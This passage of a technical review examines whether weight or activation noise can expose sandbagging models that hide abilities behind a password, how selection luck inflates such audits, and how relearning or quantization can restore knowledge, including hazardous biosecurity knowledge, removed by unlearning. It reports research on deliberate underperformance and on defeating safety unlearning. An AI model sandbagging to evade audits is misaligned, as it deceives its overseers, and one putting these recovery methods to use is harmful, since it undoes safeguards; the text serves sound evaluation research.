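Other experiments from 2025 show a similar contrast between instructed and trained concealment, but they used activation noise. Here the researcher leaves the weights alone and adds a random vector $v$ to the activity at one layer. If $h$ is the activity and $E$ is random noise on a weight matrix $W$, the two methods compare as follows:

$$\text{activation noise: } h \to h + v \qquad\qquad \text{weight noise: } Wh \to Wh + Eh$$

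Activation noise adds the same vector whatever the input, while weight noise adds a disturbance $Eh$ that depends on the input $h$. The difference is small for similar inputs, because weight noise disturbs them in similar ways. When the entries of $E$ are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the disturbances to two inputs equals the cosine of the angle between the inputs.

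The first test prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer arithmetic problems like a toddler who can't count well. Activation noise made correct answers much more common when the model had to answer immediately. Noise helped only moderately when the model could reason first, partly because the model tended to work through the problem properly despite the instruction.

The harder test used a password-locked mathematics model and 32 competition problems. When the model always chose its most probable next word (a temperature of 0), noise didn't help. When it sampled words according to their probabilities (a temperature of 1), the best of 100 random vectors helped a little. Noise may make a correct solution more likely without making it the most likely, and sampling can reveal that effect. But the best of 100 results on 32 problems may also be high by luck. If a model solves 3% of problems on average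 and gets one try at each, the best of 100 runs will usually solve four of the 32, or 12.5%.

The researcher also tried to build on these rare successes by repeatedly training the model on correct answers it had generated with noise added. The noise brought no real benefit over the same procedure without it.

With the password, the model's mathematical performance held up until the noise became quite large, so a loss of ability does not by itself explain why noise failed to unlock it. In a related experiment, an optimized activation vector partly unlocked a password-locked DeepSeek-Math-7B, raising its score from 3% to 23%, even though the search for the vector did not use correct answers.

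Long answers may be harder to restore because the concealment has to stay off at every step, and each step adds another chance of failure.

Task length can't be the whole explanation. In the audit, noise sometimes raised scores on tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag, which take many steps, but Niyigaba and colleagues' password-locked models still scored poorly under noise on multiple-choice questions.

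### How much of the rise is luck

How much luck inflates the improvement ratio depends partly on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model has true accuracy $p$ and takes a test of $n$ questions $N$ times, with independent results each time. The best score is typically about

$$p + c_N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_N$ grows slowly with the number of scores and is about 2.5 for $N = 100$. Dividing by $p$ gives the ratio that luck alone would produce:

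$$\xi_{\text{luck}} \approx 1 + c_N\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}$$

For 100 scores on a test of 100 questions:

| True accuracy | Typical best score | Ratio from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 72% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.07 |

Luck inflates the ratio more for models with low scores. A sandbagging model scores low by design, so its ratio would tend to be higher than an honest model's even if noise had no effect on either. Cedar scores 75% on the reasoning puzzles without its password and 90% with it. With the same numbers, luck alone would give ratios of about 1.14 and 1.07. That difference of 0.07 is slightly larger than the average gap of 0.056 in the audit, so some of the audit's gap may come from luck.

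The real effect of luck is probably smaller, because noisy copies of one model give similar answers. Suppose a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and each of the other 20 has an even chance of being right, depending on the noise. The average is still 60%, but the best of 100 scores is typically about 65% instead of 72%. Scores at neighboring noise scales are even more alike if the researcher reuses the same random noise and changes only its size.

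Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, measured this bias in ordinary Qwen2.5 models. They made 200 noisy copies of a model, picked the one with the best score on a selection set, and tested it on new questions. The table shows averages over five such searches:

| Model and test | Questions | Original model | Best noisy copy | Ratio |
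|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | used for selection | 37.0% | 42.8% | 1.16 |
| | new | 30.7% | 29.5% | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | used for selection | 72.0% | 78.7% | 1.09 |
| | new | 61.5% | 65.8% | 1.07 |

The first model had the higher ratio on the selection questions, but its improvement disappeared on new questions, while the second model kept most of its gain. The size of the ratio therefore didn't show which improvement was real.

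Searching harder makes the problem worse. Cendra and colleagues also used a method that chooses each new weight change based on earlier scores. In one run with the larger model, they ranked all 200 candidates by score on the selection set. Among the best candidates, these scores rose from about 80% to 88%, while accuracy on the test questions stayed at about 68%.

Gröger and colleagues found the same problem when they searched for noisy copies that were better at GSM8K. They kept the 20 best of 300 copies of each model, but on average only a fifth of those still beat the original on new problems. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the noise draw on one set of questions and calculating the ratio on another.

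### Ordinary models that improve under noise

Testing on new questions removes gains due to luck, but noise can still improve an honest model. In Gan and Isola's experiments, the best of 5,000 noisy copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 67.9% of new GSM8K problems, compared with 58.8% for the original. The ratio, 1.15, is higher than the audit's average for tasks on which the models were sandbagging.

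Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a tiny network that hadn't been trained to conceal anything. They trained it to continue several kinds of curves, including straight lines, sine waves and square waves. Given the start of a straight line, the original network continued it poorly, but some noisy copies continued it well. A network trained only on straight lines was close to perfect, and noise couldn't improve it. This fits their view that pretraining leaves the weights at a compromise between tasks.

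The large gains from combining many noisy copies may have little to do with the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) repeated the method of choosing the 50 best copies and letting them vote. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to one component of the network's first block achieved at least 85% of that gain, whichever component they chose.

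Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's score for each possible next word. Each "copy" kept the same bias for every word it wrote and every question it answered, so it consistently favored some words over others. With 1,000 copies, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise on all the weights reached 74.7%. Voting over 50 ordinary random samples from the unchanged model gave 77.7%. They conclude that the gains can come from producing varied answers, selecting the better copies and voting, without any special structure in the nearby weights.

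Voting can't explain every improvement, because a noise test scores each copy separately, as Gröger and colleagues did. Weight noise also resembles output bias most closely when the noise is mild. At σ = 0.001, Dufour and colleagues could predict 90% of the changes in the model's preferred next word by treating the noise as a simple shift in its output scores. At σ = 0.006, they could predict only 25%. Tice and colleagues' sandbagging tests used noise up to σ = 0.01.

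Output bias would still be an easy control to add to a sandbagging test. The researcher would randomly bias a suspect model's word choices many times, select the bias that scores best on one set of questions, and test it on another set, just as with weight noise. If both methods raised the score equally, the rise would not be evidence that weight noise had broken a concealment mechanism inside the network.

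## Flat loss landscapes and resistance to relearning

The sandbagging experiments test whether noise restores an ability that someone hid on purpose. Unlearning raises a similar question about knowledge that someone tried to delete. Researchers can test how deeply a model has unlearned something without adding noise, by fine-tuning the model briefly and checking whether the knowledge returns. They can then compare the result with the shape of the loss landscape. If flatness shows how thoroughly a model has changed, the deleted knowledge should be harder to restore in models that lie in flatter regions.

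### The relearning test

Unlearning needs two sets of examples. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains material the model should keep. Training then minimizes a sum of two losses:

$$\ell_f(w) + \lambda\,\ell_r(w)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it does well on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them.

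To test for relearning, a researcher fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and scores it again on questions about the forgotten material. If a few examples that don't contain the answers restore the score, the model must have kept much of the knowledge.

The knowledge can return even when fine-tuning includes no forget examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular pictures, which cut accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100%. Accuracy stayed at 50% in networks never trained on the pictures, so the fine-tuning had not simply taught the classifiers to recognize pictures of that kind. This comparison requires retraining from scratch, which is usually too expensive for large language models, so most studies of language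 models compare unlearning methods with one another instead.

### Relearning as a worst-case weight change

Relearning changes the unlearned weights by some amount δ. Fan and colleagues therefore treat it as a directed perturbation and train the model to withstand the worst one within a distance ρ:

$$\min_{w}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(w+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(w)\Big]$$

The method applies sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) only to the forget loss, with ρ = 0.01. It computes the gradient of the retain loss at the unperturbed weights.

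They also tried a version that replaces the worst change with random ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[\ell_f(w+\delta)\big] + \lambda\,\ell_r(w)$$

By the trace formula, this version penalizes the total curvature of the forget loss. It trains the model to tolerate weight noise, so it tests whether a model that tolerates noise also resists relearning. Fan and colleagues estimated the average from three noise draws.

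They tested both versions on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, using biosecurity texts as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. The baseline method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget texts as rejected answers in preference training. The score is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so a higher score means more forgetting. Random guessing among the four options gives 0.75.

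The table shows scores after relearning, averaged over five random choices of relearning samples. The last three rows cover other ways of smoothing the forget loss: averaging the weights from several points in training, penalizing curvature, and penalizing the slope.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 samples, 1 epoch | 20 samples, 2 epochs | 20 samples, 3 epochs | 60 samples, 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
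| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO + random noise | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| NPO + slope penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

All six models forgot about equally well at first, so their initial scores could not be used to predict which would resist relearning. After three training passes through 20 samples, plain NPO had almost returned to the original model's score, while the SAM version had lost only 0.15.

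General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference. The SAM and random-noise versions scored slightly lower than plain NPO on MMLU (0.42 and 0.41, against 0.44). But when Fan and colleagues added SAM to gradient difference, another unlearning method, the MMLU score rose from 0.43 to 0.46 and the score after three epochs of relearning rose from 0.36 to 0.53.

### Random noise as a stand-in for training

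Training with random noise helped, but its benefit faded as relearning continued. After one epoch, it preserved 0.08 more forgetting than plain NPO, compared with 0.13 for SAM. After three epochs, its advantage was 0.05, compared with 0.22 for SAM.

One likely reason is that relearning follows a slope. If the relearning loss is the negative of the forget loss, a first step with learning rate η raises the forget loss by about

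$$\eta\,\|\nabla \ell_f(w)\|^2$$

SAM approximately penalizes $\|\nabla \ell_f\|$, so it reduces the slope at the point where relearning starts. Noise training penalizes total curvature, much of which may lie in directions in which relearning never moves the weights. Noise training also prepares the model for a weight shift of only about σ in any one direction, and repeated training steps can soon move the weights farther.

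This can't be the full explanation, because penalizing the slope directly would then work about as well as SAM. After two epochs it scored nearly as high (0.58 against SAM's 0.63), but after three it had fallen to 0.43, about the same as random noise. The slope at the unlearned weights governs the first steps of relearning but is a poor guide to the loss farther away.

The variety of the relearning data matters too. One epoch on 60 samples shows the model as many examples as three epochs on 20. Plain NPO ended at 0.37 either way, but SAM's lead over random noise was only 0.04 with 60 different samples, compared with 0.17 with 20 repeated ones. With 40 samples, SAM and random noise tied at 0.50. So longer relearning doesn't always widen the gap. SAM may mainly keep a model from recovering broad knowledge from a few texts, which helps less when the attacker has more texts.

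This suggests that a noise test is more informative about the first few steps of relearning than about later ones. Even a short relearning test can mislead in the same way. Weight averaging was almost level with SAM after one epoch but 0.16 behind after three.

Fan and colleagues also plotted the models' prediction loss on the forget set across a plane of two random directions, much as a noise test would. The landscape was sharp around the plain NPO model and visibly smoother around all five alternatives. On the retain set, the plots hardly differed, so a noise test of the models' general abilities would have missed the difference. The five smoother models still varied in their resistance to relearning, ending between 0.42 and 0.59 after three epochs.

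### Where the method helps less

The benefit of SAM depends heavily on the unlearning method. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text by changing only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr's 32. After one epoch of relearning on 20 samples, its score fell from 0.66 to 0.39, and adding SAM raised that only to 0.42. Fan and colleagues attribute this weakness to RMU changing only a few layers while relearning can change all of them. Consistent with this, SAM helped RMU more when they perturbed layers 1 to 7 during training than when they perturbed only layers 5 to 7.

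Results were also modest when models had to forget copyrighted text. A model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books with plain NPO regained about 68% of the original model's score for verbatim recall, and one trained with SAM regained 59%. For BBC news articles, the figures were 97% and 88%. Raising ρ to 0.1 further reduced verbatim recall of the books, but also lowered the score from 35 to 24 on knowledge the model should have kept.

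Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, tested image classifiers. They had networks unlearn sets of images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, then trained them on those images again for one epoch. They used an adaptive form of SAM in pretraining, in unlearning, in both or in neither. The table gives the average rise in accuracy on the forgotten images, in percentage points, at the lowest of three relearning rates:

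| Unlearning method | Ordinary pretraining, ordinary unlearning | Ordinary pretraining, SAM unlearning | SAM pretraining, ordinary unlearning | SAM pretraining, SAM unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 8.6 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Random labels for the forget set | 7.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Sharp MinMax | 13.1 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 8.8 |

Across all three rates, SAM unlearning reduced the rise in 17 of 18 comparisons. But with gradient ascent, the reduction was at most 1.7 points, and in one case SAM made relearning slightly faster (13.0 points against 12.8). Some of the benefit may come from weaker forgetting. Tang and Khanna found that networks unlearned with SAM often kept higher accuracy on the forget set, which left them less to regain.

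SAM in pretraining had the opposite effect, making relearning faster in 17 of 18 comparisons. Flatness may protect whatever the network is learning when SAM is applied. Flat pretraining would then make the original knowledge more durable, and flat unlearning would make the forgetting more durable. If so, the flatness of an unlearned network isn't enough to show that it will resist relearning, because the flatness could come from either stage.

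Sharp MinMax complicates the link between flatness and resistance to relearning. It divides the weights into two parts, trains one with SAM on the retain set, and deliberately makes the loss sharper in the other while unlearning the forget set. This full version resisted relearning slightly better than gradient ascent with SAM in all six comparisons, though always by less than a point. However, it sharpened the loss in only a small part of the weights, and Tang and Khanna found that the whole network was still flatter than one unlearned without SAM.

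In multimodal models, which take images as well as text, the results range from near-complete resistance to a partial benefit. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, trained two such models to stop describing objects that aren't in the picture. They compared an existing method, EFUF, with their own method, SARE, which adds SAM to the loss on hallucinated objects. The table shows how many captions mentioned a nonexistent object before and after relearning on 140 samples:

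| Model | Original | EFUF | SARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.4% | 41.8% → 48.9% | 34.4% → 34.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 69.6% | 43.6% → 59.1% | 37.3% → 45.8% |

In LLaVA, relearning undid almost all of EFUF's improvement and almost none of SARE's. In mPLUG-Owl, it undid about 60% of EFUF's improvement and 26% of SARE's. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the original training samples harmed SARE more than relearning did, raising its rates to 37.9% and 47.2%.

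Fang and colleagues conclude that ordinary unlearning leaves a model in a sharp minimum and that SARE moves it to a flat one. They judged that exact sharpness would take too much computation for models of this size, so they used the loss of performance under relearning and fine-tuning as a proxy. Their results show that the training method works, but not that flatness is the reason, because the evidence for flatness is the resistance itself. A weight-noise test would have checked flatness independently with little computation, since it needs no slopes or second derivatives.

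### Paths between unlearned models

Flatness describes the surroundings of one model. Mode connectivity describes the ground between two. The simplest check mixes the weights of two models in different proportions,

$$w(t) = (1-t)\,w_1 + t\,w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and scores each mixture. If performance stays about as good all the way along, the two models are linearly connected, and researchers usually say that they lie in the same basin.

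Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, applied this idea to unlearned language models and classifiers. Along a path between two unlearned models, the loss must stay low on the retain set and high on the forget set. They tested both straight lines and curves with a trained midpoint, scoring 16 points along each path.

Models that differed only in their random seed were often connected, but training them by different methods could separate them. The largest barrier on the forget-set scores averaged 3.0 points between models with different seeds, 8.8 points when only one of the two had received its examples in a planned order, and 8.1 points when only one had used second-order optimization, which takes curvature into account.

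Two models can be joined by a smooth path even if neither has forgotten anything. Barriers shrank as models and forget sets grew, but the quality of the unlearning fell too, so some of these paths connected models that had failed in the same way. Models in the same basin can also behave differently. Along one path between two models unlearned with RMU, the scores for forgetting and retention barely changed, while a measure of whether an attacker could tell which texts had been in the training data swung across nearly its whole range, from −100 to +100.

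*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) similarly found that models unlearned with a small part of the forget set were linearly connected to those unlearned with all of it, but could be less robust to later fine-tuning. Models in the same basin can therefore differ in their resistance to relearning.

Cheng and Amiri also followed the straight line from the original model's weights to the unlearned model's. The model behaved almost like the original for much of the way and showed strong forgetting only after the weights had moved a certain distance. Verbatim recall faded first, and knowledge of the content faded later. When most of the forgetting happens near the end of the line, moving the weights slightly back would undo most of it. The forgetting would then be fragile in one direction, which random noise would almost certainly miss.

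Finally, Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of two unlearned models and three points on the path between them. The averaged model resisted fine-tuning on generic Wikipedia text much better than a model unlearned with ordinary NPO. Before this fine-tuning, its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 21.5%, against 24.1% for ordinary NPO. Both are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the averaged model had not clearly forgotten more. Cheng and Amiri attribute its resistance to a smoother loss landscape. Fan and colleagues' weight averaging also helped at first, but it lost most of its benefit after three epochs of fine-tuning on forget samples, a more direct attack than fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

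### Flatness or a different change

SAM alters every training step, so it can change where the weights end up as well as the curvature there. Fan and colleagues also chose learning rates from a fourfold range, so their models may have moved different distances from the original. A model could then resist relearning because it moved farther, or because it lost the knowledge in some other way, and its flatter loss landscape could be a side effect.

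Some evidence supports this alternative. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and whether the two models were linearly connected, predicted resistance to relearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that models resisted relearning more when their weights were randomly changed by a larger amount before they were retrained on the unlearned model's outputs.

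An experiment by Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, comes closer to separating the two explanations. They compared ways of carrying out the same unlearning task, including a zeroth-order method that never computes a slope. It shifts the weights a small distance μ forwards and backwards along random directions $u_i$ and compares the losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{\ell(w+\mu u_i)-\ell(w-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

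On average, this estimate follows the slope of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over small random changes to the weights. Training with random noise and ordinary slopes also minimizes a smoothed loss. If smoothing were all that mattered, the two methods should resist relearning about equally well.

After 100 steps of relearning on the Harry Potter books, the zeroth-order models had recovered less than any others, including models trained with random noise and ordinary gradients. They also weren't linearly connected to models unlearned with Adam, which suggests they had reached a separate basin. Models trained with cruder versions of ordinary gradients were connected to the Adam models and only occasionally resisted relearning better than the Adam models did.

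The zeroth-order models had forgotten less to begin with and had lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep, so damage could explain some of their resistance to relearning. Lang and colleagues addressed this by alternating 20 steps of Adam with 20 zeroth-order steps. The resulting models kept more of their useful knowledge and still resisted relearning better than models trained with SAM. This makes damage a less likely explanation, but it doesn't settle the role of flatness, because a separate basin may also be flatter.

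*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about unlearning. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. In classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers, SAM made unlearning more stable than it was before grokking, but this explained only part of the advantage of grokked networks. The paper attributes the rest to a reorganization of the network's internal representations. However, it compares how cleanly networks forget, not whether the knowledge comes back.

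To isolate the effect of flatness, a researcher would need to compare unlearned models that differ in how sharply the forget loss curves but match in distance from the original model, degree of forgetting and general abilities. If the flatter models relearned more slowly, flatness would be a plausible cause.

### Training for flatness and testing for it

These experiments mostly use flatness as a training goal, whereas a noise test uses it as a sign of how deeply a network has learned a behavior. Success in training for flatness doesn't validate the test, because SAM may produce both flatness and resistance to relearning in the models it trains, while models that are flat for other reasons may relearn as fast as any. Tang and Khanna noticed that unlearning by gradient ascent sometimes made a network flatter even without sharpness-aware training.

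Even training for flatness gives limited guarantees. *SAUL* (2026) describes a method that seeks a flat retain loss and keeps the forget set hard to predict at the nearby weights where it is most easily recovered. The paper states that this robustness to weight changes doesn't by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks or adversarial prompts. Relearning can move the weights outside the neighborhood that the training protected, and a prompt doesn't change the weights at all.

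To validate the diagnostic, a researcher would need a collection of models unlearned by ordinary methods, none of them trained for flatness. The researcher would measure how much weight noise each model tolerates before forgotten knowledge reappears, then run the relearning test and check whether the models rank in the same order on noise tolerance and resistance to relearning.

Multiple-choice accuracy would be a poor measure for such a test. Fan and colleagues' NPO model already scored close to chance before relearning, so noise that only damaged the model would barely change its accuracy. If accuracy stayed flat as noise increased, the forgetting could be robust, the knowledge could be gone, or the noise could be destroying the knowledge before it can resurface. The probability the model assigns to the forgotten text would be more informative, because it can rise well before accuracy does.

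## Other measures of how thoroughly knowledge was removed

Besides testing noise tolerance, researchers have judged unlearning by how far it moved the weights, which weights it moved, and whether the forgetting survives rounding the weights to lower precision. Any such measure is useful only if it predicts what knowledge further training will bring back.

Tests of a model's outputs can badly underestimate how much knowledge remains after unlearning. A membership-inference test uses a network's loss on an image to guess whether the image was in its training data. Siddiqui and colleagues ran one on a classifier after unlearning with a method called SCRUB. The test was right 51.6% of the time, close to chance and to its result on a network that had never trained on the images (52.2%). Yet the SCRUB network was among those that regained the forgotten images when fine-tuned on the retain set.

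### How far the weights moved

The simplest measure that uses the weights is the distance between their values before and after unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues compared a dozen ways of making an image classifier with about 11 million weights forget 500 unusual pictures. Classifiers whose weights had moved less generally recovered more of their knowledge of those pictures when fine-tuned on the retain set.

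A small change to the weights can leave knowledge intact because unlearning only has to change the output. Most of the computation that recognized the pictures may still be there, just as Cedar still had the hidden abilities that a single demonstration restored. The original weights are also nearby and work well on the retain set, so fine-tuning on that set can easily lead back toward them. There was no barrier of low accuracy on the straight line between the original network's weights and the SCRUB network's.

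Siddiqui and colleagues tested whether distance helps by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 to every weight, which moves a network of this size by about 66. They then trained on the retain set to repair the damage. The table compares this with training on the retain set under weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten pictures | The same after fine-tuning on the retain set | Accuracy on new pictures before that fine-tuning |
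|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 88.2% |
| Noise, then repair | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 84.5% |
| Noise, then repair | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 86.0% |

One pass after the noise removed more of the knowledge than 100 passes of weight decay. Networks that had never trained on these pictures stayed at or just below 50%, so some trace probably remained even after the noise. The noise also lowered accuracy on new pictures by several points, and the methods that best resisted relearning generally had the lowest accuracy.

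Distance from the original weights isn't always a reliable measure, even in image classifiers. One of the most resistant methods maximizes this distance, but it became vulnerable when Siddiqui and colleagues used the same settings on a network with twice as many weights. They suspect the settings were wrong for the larger network. A more basic problem is that moving the weights far doesn't necessarily remove a particular piece of knowledge, as the noise added to Qwen2.5-14B showed.

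### Which weights moved

*Distance Is Not Enough*, the paper that reported the Qwen experiment, proposes a score that depends on where the weights changed. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues run the original model on samples from the forget set and the retain set and record how active each input $j$ of each layer is, $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$. They then give every weight two importance values:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

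(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) A weight with a high $F_{ij}$ is large and receives an input that is much more active on the forget set. If $D_{ij}$ is the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight, the score is

$$\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the biggest changes fall on the most important weights. A high score therefore means unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forget set and spared those that matter for the retain set.

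This should predict relearning because training can only change a weight whose input is active. For a layer that computes $y = Wx$, the slope of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $g_i$ is the slope with respect to output $i$. If input $j$ is zero throughout the fine-tuning text, the slope is also zero, and fine-tuning leaves the edit in place. The argument is weaker if the attacker also has forget examples, because these activate those inputs again.

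Chen, Hsieh and colleagues therefore tested the score against fine-tuning on both sets together. They used five methods to make Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters forget facts about invented authors. They applied each method to each model with three sizes of forget set, which gave 30 checkpoints. They measured recovery by how much more of each forgotten answer the model could complete by itself. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1 with recovery.

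| Checkpoints | Distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| The 24 that don't use the researchers' own unlearning method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

Much of the score's success comes from separating two families of methods. Two of the five methods prune the model by setting selected weights to zero, and their average scores range from 0.4 to 3.7 (the paper multiplies scores by 100). The other three make small changes to many weights and score below 0.01. Among these three, the averages run opposite to what the score should predict. In both models, representation misdirection (RMU) had the highest score and recovered the most knowledge, while negative preference optimization (NPO) had the lowest and recovered the least. The paper acknowledges that the score separates the two families far better than it ranks methods like these three.

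A separate comparison used only the 15 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues kept the rest of the score the same and replaced the measure of a weight's importance:

| Importance of a weight based on | Rank correlation with recovery |
|---|---|
| Activity of its input (the original score) | −0.92 |
| Integrated gradients (slopes averaged along a path) | −0.84 |
| Hessian | −0.79 |
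| An estimate of influence | +0.25 |
| Fisher information | +0.57 |

The Hessian version multiplies each weight's curvature by its squared value to estimate how much deleting the weight would raise the loss. Its correlation suggests that curvature helps to predict relearning when it shows where an edit changed the network. A weight-noise test loses this information because it adds all the curvatures together. Fisher information, the average squared slope, is a common substitute for the Hessian that takes less compute, but its correlation here had the wrong sign.

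The reported correlation of −0.92 between score and recovery needs checking, because the values the paper lists for these 15 checkpoints give only about −0.66. The same list gives −0.56 for distance, exactly as reported. Rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the difference between −0.92 and −0.66. If the listed values are right, the score predicts recovery only slightly better than distance does in this model.

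Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used noise only as a control, adding it to models to produce large weight changes that were not real unlearning. In Qwen2.5-14B, noise with σ = 0.004 barely reduced hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and fine-tuning on the retain set then lowered accuracy slightly further, from 56.2% to 53.5%. Someone looking only for recovery would have called this model robust, although it had almost no lost knowledge to recover. The alignment score was only 0.39, compared with 9.20 for the researchers' own pruning method. Halving the noise scale did not change the score, because it is based on a cosine, which does not depend on the size of the weight change.

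The study did not measure how much noise each unlearned model could tolerate, so it can't show whether noise tolerance predicts relearning better or worse than distance or the alignment score does.

Any such comparison also depends on the relearning test. In the 3-billion-parameter model with the largest forget set, RMU's extraction score (from 0, nothing recoverable, to 1) rose by 0.02 after fine-tuning on the retain set and by 0.04 after fine-tuning on the forget set. Fine-tuning on both raised it by 0.78. Longer training narrows the differences between methods. After ten passes through both sets, the pruned 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 and the RMU model 1.00, while a model that had never learned the facts reached 0.37. These measures may therefore be better at predicting how fast knowledge returns than whether it returns.

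### Rounding the weights

Quantization gives another way to disturb an unlearned model without training it. With $N$ bits, a simple version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Unlike random noise, this disturbance is the same each time the procedure is repeated. Each weight shifts by an amount that depends on its own value and is at most half a step.

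Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding can restore knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. Averaged over unlearning methods that also protect the retain set, models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The table shows verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books:

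| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, staying close to the original on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

In the control in the last row, rounding did not raise recall in a model that had not trained on the books, so the text recovered from the unlearned models must have come from what remained in their weights.

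Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the size of the updates. Unlearning usually uses a low learning rate to protect other abilities, so it changes each weight very little. If the original and the unlearned value lie in the same rounding interval, both become the same number and the update vanishes. A 4-bit step is 16 times as wide as an 8-bit step, which would explain why 8 bits did little harm. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that a small update doesn't always vanish, because a weight may lie close to the edge of its interval. For a weight at a random position, an update of size $\delta$ smaller than the step survives with probability

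$$P(\text{rounded value changes}) = \frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the narrowest intervals of a common 4-bit format are about 0.00084 wide. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that typical updates were 47 to 828 times smaller than this. By the formula, at most about one weight in 47 would change its rounded value, or one in 828 for the smallest of these updates.

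The size argument is incomplete, though. A weight that does cross into the next interval jumps by a whole step, so the average change is

$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta = \delta$$

just as it was before rounding. Across billions of weights spread evenly within their intervals, the few large jumps move the model about as far in the direction of unlearning as the many small updates did. If the model's behavior changed in proportion to that movement, most of the forgetting should survive. The rounding errors in all the other directions must therefore matter too.

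Sharp curvature in the loss could explain why rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, moved an unlearned model's weights along two random directions and found that the forget loss curved much more sharply than the retain loss. They argue that forgetting holds only in a narrow region of weight space and that rounding pushes the model out of it.

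A weight-noise test could help separate the two explanations. A researcher would add Gaussian noise to the unlearned model's weights, with the same standard deviation as the rounding errors, about $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$. If forgetting holds only in a narrow region around those weights, the noise should bring back much of the knowledge. If the knowledge returns because rounding gives the old and new weights the same values, the noise should restore far less, since it doesn't remove the unlearning update.

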